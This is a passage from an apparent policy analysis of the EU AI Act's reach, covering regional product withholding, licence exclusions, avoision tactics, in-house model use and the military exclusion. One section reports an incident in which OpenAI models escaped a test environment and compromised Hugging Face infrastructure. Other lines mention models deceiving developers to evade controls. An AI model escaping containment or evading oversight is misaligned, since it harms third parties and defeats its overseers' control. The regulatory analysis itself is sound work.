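Apple may also have wanted to put pressure on the Commission. Laurence's *Siri AI en Europe* reports Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman's view that Apple was using the assistant's absence to turn frustrated customers against the rules. An earlier set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, reached European iPhones in March 2025, about five months after its launch elsewhere. In June 2026 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, held talks with Commissioner Virkkunen that an EU spokesperson called constructive, according to MacRumors (2026). But in early December Siri AI was still missing from iPhones and iPads in the EU and Apple had given no release date, as Actualidad iPhone's *Siri AI* reports. In Gurman's best case, it will arrive at the end of March 2027, according to Heute's *Apple-KI*.

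Apple loses less by withholding Siri AI than a frontier developer would lose by withholding a model. Europe, including countries outside the EU, brings in nearly 27 percent of Apple's sales, according to PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple's Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*, and Apple still sells iPhones there without the assistant. It risks losing only the customers who would have bought a phone for Siri AI. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so they would lose the revenue from any model they withheld in Europe, which makes them more likely to comply, or to sell without fully complying.

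### Licences that exclude Europeans

A company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download can't block a region as easily as a website can, because copies spread from one server to another, but it can still refuse permission to use the model there. Meta did this with its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024. The terms gave people who live in the EU, and companies whose principal place of business is there, no rights to the versions that can process images. Meta had complained that summer that European regulation was unpredictable, after the Irish data protection authority asked it to pause plans for training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Llama 4, released in April 2025, came with the same exclusion. The exclusion applies only to those Llama models, because a licence for one model does not carry over to a company's later ones.

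The exclusion depends on where the user is based, not on where the model runs. A French company may not build with the model even on a server in Texas, while an American company may use it in its Paris office. Meta made an exception for end users, so Europeans may use a finished product that contains the model. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, excluded more countries. The licence for its video model HunyuanVideo, released in December 2024, does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

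Such a clause protects the developer more than it keeps the model out of Europe. Anyone can download the files from a copy, and the developer has little reason to sue a student in Munich for using them. The clause mainly serves as evidence that the developer did not offer the model in the EU. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines partly accept this. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, including any use of the model in products for the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. The provider's duties then pass from a large developer, which knows how it trained the model, to a smaller company that usually doesn't. Meta's exception for end users probably makes its exclusion too narrow for this purpose, since it allows products containing the model to reach Europeans.

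### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the opposite response to strict European rules, in which companies follow them everywhere. Bradford lists five conditions for it:

- The regulating market is so large that companies don't want to lose it.
- Its government has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so that a product that meets them is legal almost everywhere.
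- The rules apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such as capital.
- Making one version for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate version for the strict market.

The AI Act meets the fourth condition because its duties depend on sales in Europe. It is less certain that it meets the first. The EU has about 450 million consumers, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that it has only limited leverage in the AI value chain, the sequence of suppliers from chips to finished products. The fifth condition decides most cases, as an invented example shows.

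Suppose a developer earns 400 million euros a year from Europe. A separate European version that follows the rules would cost 150 million a year, and following them everywhere would cost 60 million. The developer follows them everywhere, which is the Brussels effect. If following them everywhere costs 200 million instead, perhaps because customers elsewhere dislike the result, the developer makes the separate version. If following them everywhere costs 500 million and a separate version costs 450 million, the developer withdraws from Europe. A rule that can't be confined to one region can therefore spread worldwide or drive the developer out, depending on what it costs to follow.

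The case for a Brussels effect in AI rests on the cost of training. A developer trains a large model once and sells it everywhere. If European law requires the developer to leave out works whose authors object, using those works for other customers means training a second model. Safety tests done for Europe also cover the same model elsewhere. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, that companies, especially large American ones with high-risk systems, were likely to apply its standards worldwide for some products.

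Product features are much easier to divide by country. Apple now allows alternative app stores and downloads from websites in the EU, but not worldwide, according to Pplware's *Não está fácil! Apple e UE já se reuniram 250 vezes*. It also lets other companies' browser engines, the software that displays web pages, run on iPhones in the EU. According to Shivam's *Why Mozilla wants EU to challenge Apple's iPhone browser restrictions*, Mozilla complains that Apple's conditions would force it to build a separate app for its Firefox browser and make users move their bookmarks and passwords by hand. Apple has designed its compliance to limit the rule's effects to Europe, much as Facebook did with privacy law in 2018.

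The evidence about the AI Act itself is thin. The duties on high-risk systems, which Siegmann and Anderljung had most in mind, had not taken effect by December 2026. For general-purpose models, one test is the public summary of training data that Article 53(1)(d) requires. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) complained that OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral had launched new models in the EU without a meaningful summary. Rather than withhold the models from Europe, all three companies sold them there with only brief descriptions, at a time when the Commission couldn't yet fine the companies.

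By August 2026, when enforcement became possible, compliance had improved. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* criticises many of the summaries for vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. The summaries are still useful outside Europe, since an American author can read one written for the EU. Rules that require publication therefore have effects in other countries even if the company doesn't choose to follow them there.

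Resemblance between laws is weaker evidence of European influence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares American state bills with the AI Act and with companies' own safety frameworks. It finds a partial consensus, which it attributes to governments and companies influencing one another. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, so some of what looks like European influence on California may have come from the companies.

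### Risks that cross borders

How much a withdrawal matters depends on whom the rule protects. If the rule protects the people who use a product, withdrawal achieves much of what the law intends. A biased hiring tool can't harm European job applicants if no European employer can buy it. Europeans also lose the product's benefits, which may outweigh the harm they avoid.

Keeping a product out of a country doesn't protect people there from harm that its users cause from abroad. Suppose a developer sells a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, but keeps it out of the EU to avoid the rules there. A criminal outside Europe uses the model to break into a German hospital's computers. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks and to report serious incidents, but only if they place the model on the EU market. German criminal law applies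 to the attacker, if the police can find him, but the Act didn't require the developer to test the model.

The hospital may even be worse off than without the Act, because its own security staff can't buy the model to find the flaws first. Something similar has happened for other reasons. GovAI notes that developers released several models in 2026, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. Considering these releases and the June order on Anthropic's models, GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

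Withdrawing a product from a country also has less effect when people there can use a comparable one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines what a laboratory achieves by holding back a model when others release similar ones. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, with six smaller versions, under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. The release shortened any head start that an American laboratory could gain by withholding its own model. Moonshot, another Chinese company, offered its model Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, so few people can run it on their own machines, while R1's smaller versions need far less hardware. The effect of a release therefore depends on who can use it, since a well-funded criminal group could run a large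 model that an ordinary European business couldn't.

Data protection law has a similar problem, because a company can use Europeans' data without having European customers. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police a tool for searching them. In September 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million for building a database that included Dutch people's faces. Clearview said that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The authority had claimed jurisdiction over Clearview, but the company had no European revenue or property to seize.

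A duty that applies only to models sold in the EU gives the EU influence over a dangerous model only while the developer wants European customers. If the EU makes the duty stricter, it may get better tests from developers that stay, but it risks getting none from those that leave. For a model sold only elsewhere, safety testing depends on the developer's choice or the law of the countries where the developer works and sells.

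## Using a model without placing it on the market

A developer can stay in a country and keep its customers there, yet avoid most of that country's AI rules for a particular model by not supplying the model to anyone. Product law generally works this way. A carmaker needs approval before it sells a car, but not before it drives a prototype on its own test track. The EU AI Act grew out of European product-safety law, and most of its duties on general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market.

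An unreleased AI model can write its developer's software, run experiments and help train its successor. If it escapes its test environment, it can also get into other people's computers. An unsold car, by contrast, earns its maker nothing and rarely hurts anyone outside the test track. Keeping a model in-house is one of several ways to comply with the wording of the Act while defeating its purpose.

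### Avoision under the AI Act

Such conduct is avoision, the grey area between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) searches the AI Act for openings for it, as security testers search a computer system for weak points. The paper includes a tactic only if it follows the letter of the law, runs against its intent and benefits the company. Estimates of the cost of bringing one system or model into compliance run as high as €400,000, while the heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. A company therefore has reason to avoid the duties without openly breaking the law.

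Yew and colleagues sort the tactics into three tiers, according to how much of the Act a company escapes:

- Scope: the company arranges its business so that the Act doesn't apply at all.
- Exemptions: the company claims one of the Act's exemptions, such as those for scientific research and open-source software.
- Categories: the company accepts that the Act applies but gets itself or its product into a category with lighter duties.

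Suppose a Dutch bank pays a contractor in Manila to assess loan applications with software that scores each applicant, which is a high-risk use under the Act. If the contractor sends back the scores, the Act applies, because the bank uses the system's output in the Union. If the contractor instead has an employee look at each score and write a recommendation, and sends only the recommendation, it can argue that the Act does not apply because the bank received a human judgement rather than the system's output.

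Having an employee make the final decision hardly helps the applicant, because people tend to rely too much on advice from AI. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement. It held that a German credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relied heavily on it, even though the lender formally decided. A court that reasoned this way about the AI Act would ask how often the employee in Manila disagreed with the software. The tactic also requires paying an employee, so it suits loans and job applications but would not work for a chatbot with millions of users.

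An example of the exemptions tier is a company developing a hiring tool. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company builds specifically for scientific research and uses for nothing else. The company moves the team into a research laboratory, publishes a few papers without the code, patents the results and hires the best people in the field. When its smaller rivals have given up, it brings the tool to market and starts to comply. Yew and colleagues think this could respect the wording of the exemption while undermining the Act's aim of fair competition. They also describe a less overt version, in which managers avoid asking whether data collected for research has ended up in commercial products.

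However, the research label protects a company less than it seems to. Article 2(8) already exempts research and testing on a product until the company markets it or puts it into service, so the label helps only once a tool is in use. Recital 25 also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, and a team that planned to sell its hiring tool would struggle to show that science was its sole purpose.

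The exemption can also fail to protect the researchers it was meant for. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish code and models alongside their papers, as is normal in the field, may become liable under the Act. Companies that don't publish their code or models avoid this risk.

The open-source exemption is of little use to frontier developers. Under Article 2(12), AI systems released under free and open-source licences are outside the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under its prohibitions or have transparency duties. Open general-purpose models get a narrower exemption. Their providers escape some documentation duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and models with systemic risk do not qualify, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains. These are the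 most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single calculations. Smaller developers have more to gain from what critics call "open-washing", or claiming to be open while withholding documentation or publishing a model that hardly anyone else can afford to run.

The categories tier works because the Act is stricter with high-risk systems than with general-purpose models. Software that marks school exams, for example, is high-risk. A company could offer the same capability as part of a general assistant and mention education as one of its many uses. If a school then uses the assistant to mark exams, contrary to the company's stated purpose, Article 25 can make the school the provider, with all the provider's duties. But the Act judges a system's intended purpose partly by its advertising, so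 the company can't advertise exam marking to schools and then deny that it was intended, and it loses some sales as a result.

Most of this is hypothesis. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoision of the AI Act and that court rulings might make some of the tactics implausible. They rely on precedents from other fields, where similar tactics have had mixed results. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in international whaling rules. When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get similar crops that the rules didn't cover. But American defendants who claimed a research defence for commercial projects lost their patent cases, and Google failed to get a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law dismissed by arguing that the conduct had taken place on remote servers.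 The main reason to use two of the three tactics described above is to escape the high-risk duties, which don't yet apply, so companies have had little reason to try them.

### In-house use and the text of the Act

In-house use already happens on a large scale. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate from METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes AI research as one of the most consequential uses of these models, because a model can then help build a more capable one before anyone outside the company has examined either.

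The Act covers a system that a provider supplies for its own use in the Union, but covers a general-purpose model only once the provider places it on the market. Article 3 defines this as the first time a provider supplies the model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model also excludes any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before it reaches the market.

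Most of the duties that would constrain a frontier developer apply to the model. An internal coding assistant isn't a high-risk system, so its developer would have few duties if it were treated only as a system. But the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as placed on the market under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

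An insurer that used its own general-purpose model to decide European claims would clearly meet this test. A frontier developer that uses an unreleased model to write code for a chatbot sold in Europe is a harder case. The developer could argue that the model isn't essential because its engineers could write the code themselves, but that argument becomes less convincing as the model writes more of the code.

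The test comes from Recital 97, under which the duties on models don't apply to "purely internal processes" that meet neither condition. The recital, which Mishcon de Reya reprints, then adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The exception would therefore not help a frontier developer if its model counts as a general-purpose model under the Act.

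### The argument that unreleased models are covered

Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published on the legal website Lawfare in September, that companies can't assume the models they keep in-house are outside the Act. She considers the question especially important because developers increasingly use AI to build AI, often internally.

Pistillo works out the legal steps in most detail:

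1. A frontier model is of little use to a developer's staff on its own. They need it connected to code, computers and other tools, and this makes it part of an AI system.
2. If employees in the Union can use that system, the developer has supplied it for its own use there and has put it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market.
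4. The duties on providers of general-purpose models then apply.

He adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to internal systems that run on weaker, specialised models but not to those that run on the most capable general-purpose ones.

The main objection is that the third step depends on a recital, and recitals only guide interpretation, as the Court of Justice held in a 1989 judgment that Pistillo cites. He applies a similar principle to Recital 109. It could be read as exempting any model used only for scientific research, whatever its original purpose, but he rejects this reading because it would depart from Article 2(6). An opponent can make the same argument against the third step. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service for systems and only placing on the market for models, so a recital that treats putting into service as placing on the market comes close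 to changing the article.

The definition in Article 3(63) is a further obstacle. If a model used only for research isn't a general-purpose model until it reaches the market, the word "always" in Recital 97 doesn't apply to it. Supporters of coverage can reply that the recital limits this exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that also reviews contracts or maintains the company's website has other purposes.

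Pistillo's second route is to read "placing on the market" as including supply for use in the provider's own business. The EU's deforestation regulation defines commercial activity this way. But he doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and recognises that it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

The second step may be the easiest for a company to avoid, because it requires use "in the Union". A developer could deny its Dublin and Paris offices access to the unreleased model and let its Californian staff use it. Article 2(1)(c) would still apply if the company sent the system's output to its European staff, but the company could withhold the output too. These measures would be a small burden for a developer that does most of its research in the United States, and they wouldn't make the model any safer. The argument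 for coverage is therefore fairly strong when European employees use the model and weak when they don't.

### When in-house use counts as research

A developer whose in-house system does fall under the Act might claim one of the research exemptions. Article 2(8) wouldn't help for long, because it stops applying once the model goes into use, which includes staff using the finished model to design other models.

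Article 2(6) is more promising for the developer, because the Act doesn't define "scientific research and development". Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. It has a separate category for research to develop a product or scale up production. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave in order to study the behaviour would count as scientific, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

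The analogy is useful but, as Pistillo acknowledges, limited. Scale is a poor test of whether work is scientific, since the Large Hadron Collider is plainly scientific and enormous. Purpose is hard to judge too, because a theoretical discovery about how models learn may become the basis of the next product. EU data protection law also takes a broad view of scientific research, which includes privately funded work. Yew and colleagues worry that Article 2(6) doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, and they are right about the text. Still, a developer would have to show that it built the model specifically for science and uses it for nothing else, which is hard for a general-purpose model that it also uses to improve its products.

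Releasing a model later can bring its earlier in-house use under the Act. Arnold & Porter notes that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and that the duties apply throughout the lifecycle. To show compliance, developers can sign a code of practice under which they are asked to report how they have used a model, including to develop other models.

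A developer that never releases a model may avoid all of this and still profit from the model. It could keep its strongest model in-house, train a smaller one on that model's output (a technique called distillation), and place only the smaller one on the market. Yew and colleagues discuss distillation for a different purpose, staying below the 10^25 threshold.

### State laws in the United States

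California's SB 53 avoids much of this difficulty because it applies to companies that train frontier models, whether or not they sell them. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

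SB 53's rule on in-house use is clearer than anything in the AI Act. But the developer assesses the risk itself, decides how much is acceptable and sends the state only a summary, which the public can't obtain under the state's public records law. SB 53 also requires a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer makes the model available to a third party, so a model used only in-house needs none. The state can fine a developer that ignores its own framework, but the law gives it no power to stop the developer from using a model.

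SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden a developer to use a covered model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable critical harm.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also moved from a ban to disclosure. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment and prohibited deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in return for amendments, and the final law follows California's closely, including on internal use. However, it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

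These laws cover in-house models more reliably than the AI Act does because different conditions trigger them, but both states dropped the ban on dangerous use that their legislatures had first approved. If the AI Act does apply to an in-house model, it imposes heavier duties, because the provider must reduce systemic risks as well as describe how it handles them.

### An incident that began in a test

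In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, cited by Andrš, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. Hugging Face had not bought that model and no customer had misused it, so a law that applies only once a model is sold would have come too late to require any precautions.

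OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and told the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. If a developer had never placed any of the models involved on the market, its duty to report would depend on how Recital 97 is interpreted, which is unsettled.

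California's law might not have required a report either. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events involving death, injury or catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody could fall outside the definition, even though a regulator would want that kind of warning.

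Regulators also have trouble examining models that few outsiders can use. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May 2026 the Commission was relying on OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, and still had no access to Claude Mythos after four or five meetings with Anthropic. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting market access does not threaten a developer that never meant to sell the model. A fine or a compulsory evaluation would, but the Commission would first have to learn that the model exists and then persuade a court that the Act covers it.

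## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national-security uses

A company that keeps a model in-house avoids most of the EU AI Act because the model has no customers. A company can also avoid the Act by selling AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which the Act does not cover. This national-security exemption is in Article 2(3), and Recital 24 explains how to interpret it.

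Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya reprints beside the recital, has three parts. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect the member states' powers over national security. The second excludes military and national-security uses. The third covers systems that stay outside the EU. If a Virginia company analyses satellite images on its own servers and sends the results to the Polish army, the output rule in Article 2(1)(c) would normally bring the company under the Act. The third part prevents this as long as the army uses the results only for military purposes.

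### The treaty basis and the drafting

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect its members' essential functions, including keeping law and order and safeguarding national security. It adds that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, but makes no such provision for law and order. The EU can therefore regulate police software much more freely than it can regulate intelligence services.

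Recital 24 cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union to justify both the military and the national-security exclusions, and gives a further reason for each. For military uses, it describes public international law as the better framework for regulating lethal force. For national security, it cites the operational needs of the security services and the national rules that already govern them.

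The treaty does not settle how wide the exclusion had to be. In April 2021 the Commission proposed to leave out only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the civil-society organisation European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, records that Slovenia added national security to the text while chairing the Council of the EU in the second half of 2021. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 still mentioned only military purposes, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, secured the wider exclusion in the final negotiations.

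The final text also drops the word "developed". The exclusion in the Commission's first text depended partly on why a system was built, whereas it now depends on why the system is sold, put into service or used. A system that began in a military laboratory therefore does not stay excluded because of its origin.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar, points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the governments had proposed almost the same wording in 2021 for the ePrivacy Regulation, a planned law on confidential communications. She reads both texts as a response to the EU's Court of Justice, which had been narrowing governments' room to invoke national security.

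### The wording, phrase by phrase

The phrase "where and in so far" limits the exclusion to particular sales and uses of a system. An image-analysis program that is exempt while an army uses it to find tanks can be covered by the Act when a city uses it to find illegally parked cars. Under Recital 24, this is true even if the change of use is temporary.

Most disputes about the exclusion will concern the word "exclusively". Suppose a company offers a facial recognition system to both the police and an intelligence agency. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) use a similar example and treat the system as dual-use, meaning that it has civilian as well as military or security purposes. If a system has even one civilian purpose, the company must meet all the Act's requirements for it. The intelligence agency, however, has no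 duties under the Act when it uses the system only for national security, because the Act excludes that use.

The words "with or without modification" cover the common case of an army buying a commercial product. The Act does not apply when a defence ministry uses an office translation program to read captured documents, whether or not it adapts the program for that job. The seller still has any duties under the Act that arise from its civilian sales.

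"Regardless of the type of entity" means that the exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, not on who the user is. If an intelligence agency hires a private firm to scan faces in a crowd in real time, the firm's work is also outside the Act under the Commission's guidelines. By the same reasoning, the Act can cover a defence ministry's civilian uses of AI. Modulos, which sells software for AI compliance, classes recruitment tools used by ministries and defence contractors as high-risk when the use is civilian. A ministry that ranks applicants for an accounting job with AI would struggle to call that a military purpose, though ranking applicants for a special-forces unit is harder to classify.

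The Act applies to police work. Its definition of law enforcement, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* page, includes preventing threats to public security and covers firms that act on the police's behalf. The Commission's guidelines also place Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, under the Act. Citing the Court of Justice, the guidelines exclude road safety and the running of the courts from national security.

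The Act does not define "military", and during the negotiations the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked whether the term covered peacekeeping, conflict prevention and humanitarian missions. The final text only partly settles this. It added "defence" to the excluded purposes, but Recital 24 lists humanitarian purposes among the uses that bring a system back under the Act. An army may therefore have to comply when it identifies refugees by their faces to hand out food, but not when it uses the same cameras to guard its base.

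### One tool and three customers

An invented example shows how these phrases work together. A Belgian company makes a tool that reads large numbers of reports and messages and links the people, places and vehicles mentioned in them. The tool runs on a general-purpose model that the company licenses from an American developer.

At first the company sells the tool only to the Belgian defence ministry, which uses it to follow foreign troop movements. Under the Act, the company has no duties as the tool's provider and the ministry has none as its deployer. The Act's prohibitions do not apply either. Article 5 forbids using AI to build a face database by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. It would not stop the ministry from doing this for a purely military purpose, though other laws might.

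The company then offers the same tool to the federal police for drug investigations. Because it now sells the tool for both an excluded purpose and one that the Act covers, it becomes the provider of a dual-use system, and the police become a deployer. The ministry's legal position does not change. The police may not use the tool to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person, and a company that breaks this prohibition risks the Act's heaviest fines.

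If the police use the tool to profile suspects or judge how reliable evidence is, it will probably be a high-risk system. The company must then control the risks, document its data and design the tool so that people can oversee it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the July 2026 amendments, says these duties were postponed by 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include police work, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. They will start in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Until then, selling to the police places a much lighter burden on the company than the text of Article 2(3) suggests.

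The result differs if the ministry lends its copy to the police without the company's involvement. Under Recital 24, the police must then ensure that the system complies, because they are using it for the new purpose. The Commission's guidelines add that they must check compliance beforehand. But the police would need records of how the company trained and tested the tool, and the company had no duty to keep any. Article 25 may even make the police the tool's provider, just as it can make a school the provider of a general assistant that it uses to mark exams.

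In an epidemic, the ministry also sends a copy to a civilian hospital, which uses it to search patient records and decide whom to treat first. The Act would apply even if the hospital used it for only a few weeks. Annex III lists emergency triage as high-risk, so the hospital would take on heavy duties once those rules apply. If it used the same tool only to sort suppliers' invoices, it would have almost no duties under the Act. The Commission published draft guidelines on this kind of classification on 19 May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). In either case, data protection law would apply if the tool processed patients' or employees' data.

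The company could also market a hospital version itself. It would then be the provider, and the software might count as a medical device, with duties from August 2028. National authorities would supervise it. The Commission's AI Office would normally take over if the company had also built the underlying model, but Shumaker's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the amendments, lists medical devices among the exceptions that stay with national authorities.

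This scheme is weakest when a military AI system is lent to a hospital. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect most repurposed military systems to be high-risk and to need the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. They ask what guarantees that anyone will comply. The question is reasonable because a doctor who receives useful software in an emergency is unlikely to check Recital 24 first, and no authority keeps a list of defence systems that would reveal the transfer.

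### Whether the exclusion covers models

The American developer's position in the example is less clear, because the exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to systems and general-purpose models, and the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) also mention both. The legislators evidently knew how to exempt models but did not do so here.

The Act's military exclusion, like its open-source exemption in Article 2(12), refers only to AI systems. The chapter on general-purpose models separately exempts open models from some duties, but it has no exemption for defence. On a literal reading, a developer that supplies a general-purpose model to a defence ministry therefore keeps all its duties as a model provider, including those on systemic risk if the model is among the most capable.

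Little published commentary directly addresses whether the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to a model that only armed forces can buy. Modulos, writing about civilian products that defence contractors sell, notes that the duties on models "sit separately on the model provider". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, covers a model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply to one product. None of these sources considers a model sold only to armed forces.

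The best argument that the exclusion also covers models is the first part of Article 2(3), which is not limited to systems and says that the Act shall not affect the member states' powers over national security. If France commissioned a secret model for its intelligence service, a duty to publish a summary of the training data, or to let the Commission test the model, would affect those powers. The European Commission's *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025), a package of proposals to speed up rearmament, also describes the Act as excluding the development and use of AI exclusively for defence, without distinguishing models from systems. But that is one sentence in a policy paper about other matters, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a model.

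In practice the answer depends on what the developer sells elsewhere:

- **A model already on the EU market.** The developer has the duties because of its civilian sales, and a defence contract does not remove them. This is the position of the American developer in the example, at all three steps, and of most frontier developers that sell in Europe.
- **A defence version of such a model.** The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat what a provider later does to its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer's duties therefore probably extend to the defence version, although a developer could argue that the exclusion covers changes made for the armed forces.
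- **A model trained from the start for defence customers alone.** The literal reading includes it and the treaty argument takes it out. The treaty argument would probably succeed for a model that a member state had commissioned. It is weaker for a model that a company built on its own initiative and offered to several governments.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company builds into its own defence tool when it sells only the tool. Recital 97 would normally count the model as placed on the market too, but if the Act does not apply to the sale of the tool, it is hard to see why that sale should trigger duties for the model inside it.

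A frontier developer that works for the military must still follow the Act's rules on models if it also wants European civilian customers. But those rules don't control what the military does with the model. For example, the developer must consider whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, while the defence ministry decides how accurate a list of targets must be.

### The conflict with La Quadrature du Net

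Vogiatzoglou's main objection to Article 2(3) rests on an October 2020 judgment. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and others had challenged French and Belgian laws that made telecoms and internet companies keep data about their customers' communications, partly for the intelligence services. Governments argued that Article 4(2) of the treaty put the matter outside EU law.

The Court of Justice disagreed and held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security. EU privacy rules applied because the states had imposed duties on private companies. If a state intercepted communications itself and required nothing of the companies, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights would govern the interception.

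Vogiatzoglou concludes that the national-security exception covers only purely governmental activity. But Article 2(3) also covers private firms, since it applies regardless of the type of entity. The Court's interpretation of the treaties ranks above an ordinary EU regulation, so on this view the clause arguably conflicts with higher law and a future judgment could narrow it. In its report *Automating Authority*, Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, also lists the scope of the national-security exemption among the points where the Act conflicts with the Court's case law or other EU law, and it expects a good deal of litigation.

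The argument has a gap. The Court decided that the treaty does not automatically remove national-security measures from an EU law that otherwise covers them, but not that every EU law must cover them. The legislators could have limited the Act to toys and lifts, so they were probably free to leave out defence contractors. Constantino and van der Linden claim, more carefully, that the treaty did not require the AI Act to exempt national security. This undermines Recital 24's justification that the exclusion follows from the treaty, but it doesn't make the exclusion unlawful.

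The older privacy directive also worded its exception differently. It excluded "activities" concerning state security, which the Court could interpret as activities of the state. Article 2(3) covers every type of entity, which leaves a court much less room for that interpretation. A court could still read "exclusively" and "national security" narrowly, and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission's guidelines call for a narrow reading of the exclusions.

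The guidelines do not resolve the conflict. They quote the Court's statement, from a British case decided on the same day, that protecting national security does not exempt states from EU law. Three paragraphs later, they treat a private operator as outside the Act when it scans faces in public for an intelligence agency. Vogiatzoglou thinks EU law should apply in a situation close to this one.

### Telling national security from public security

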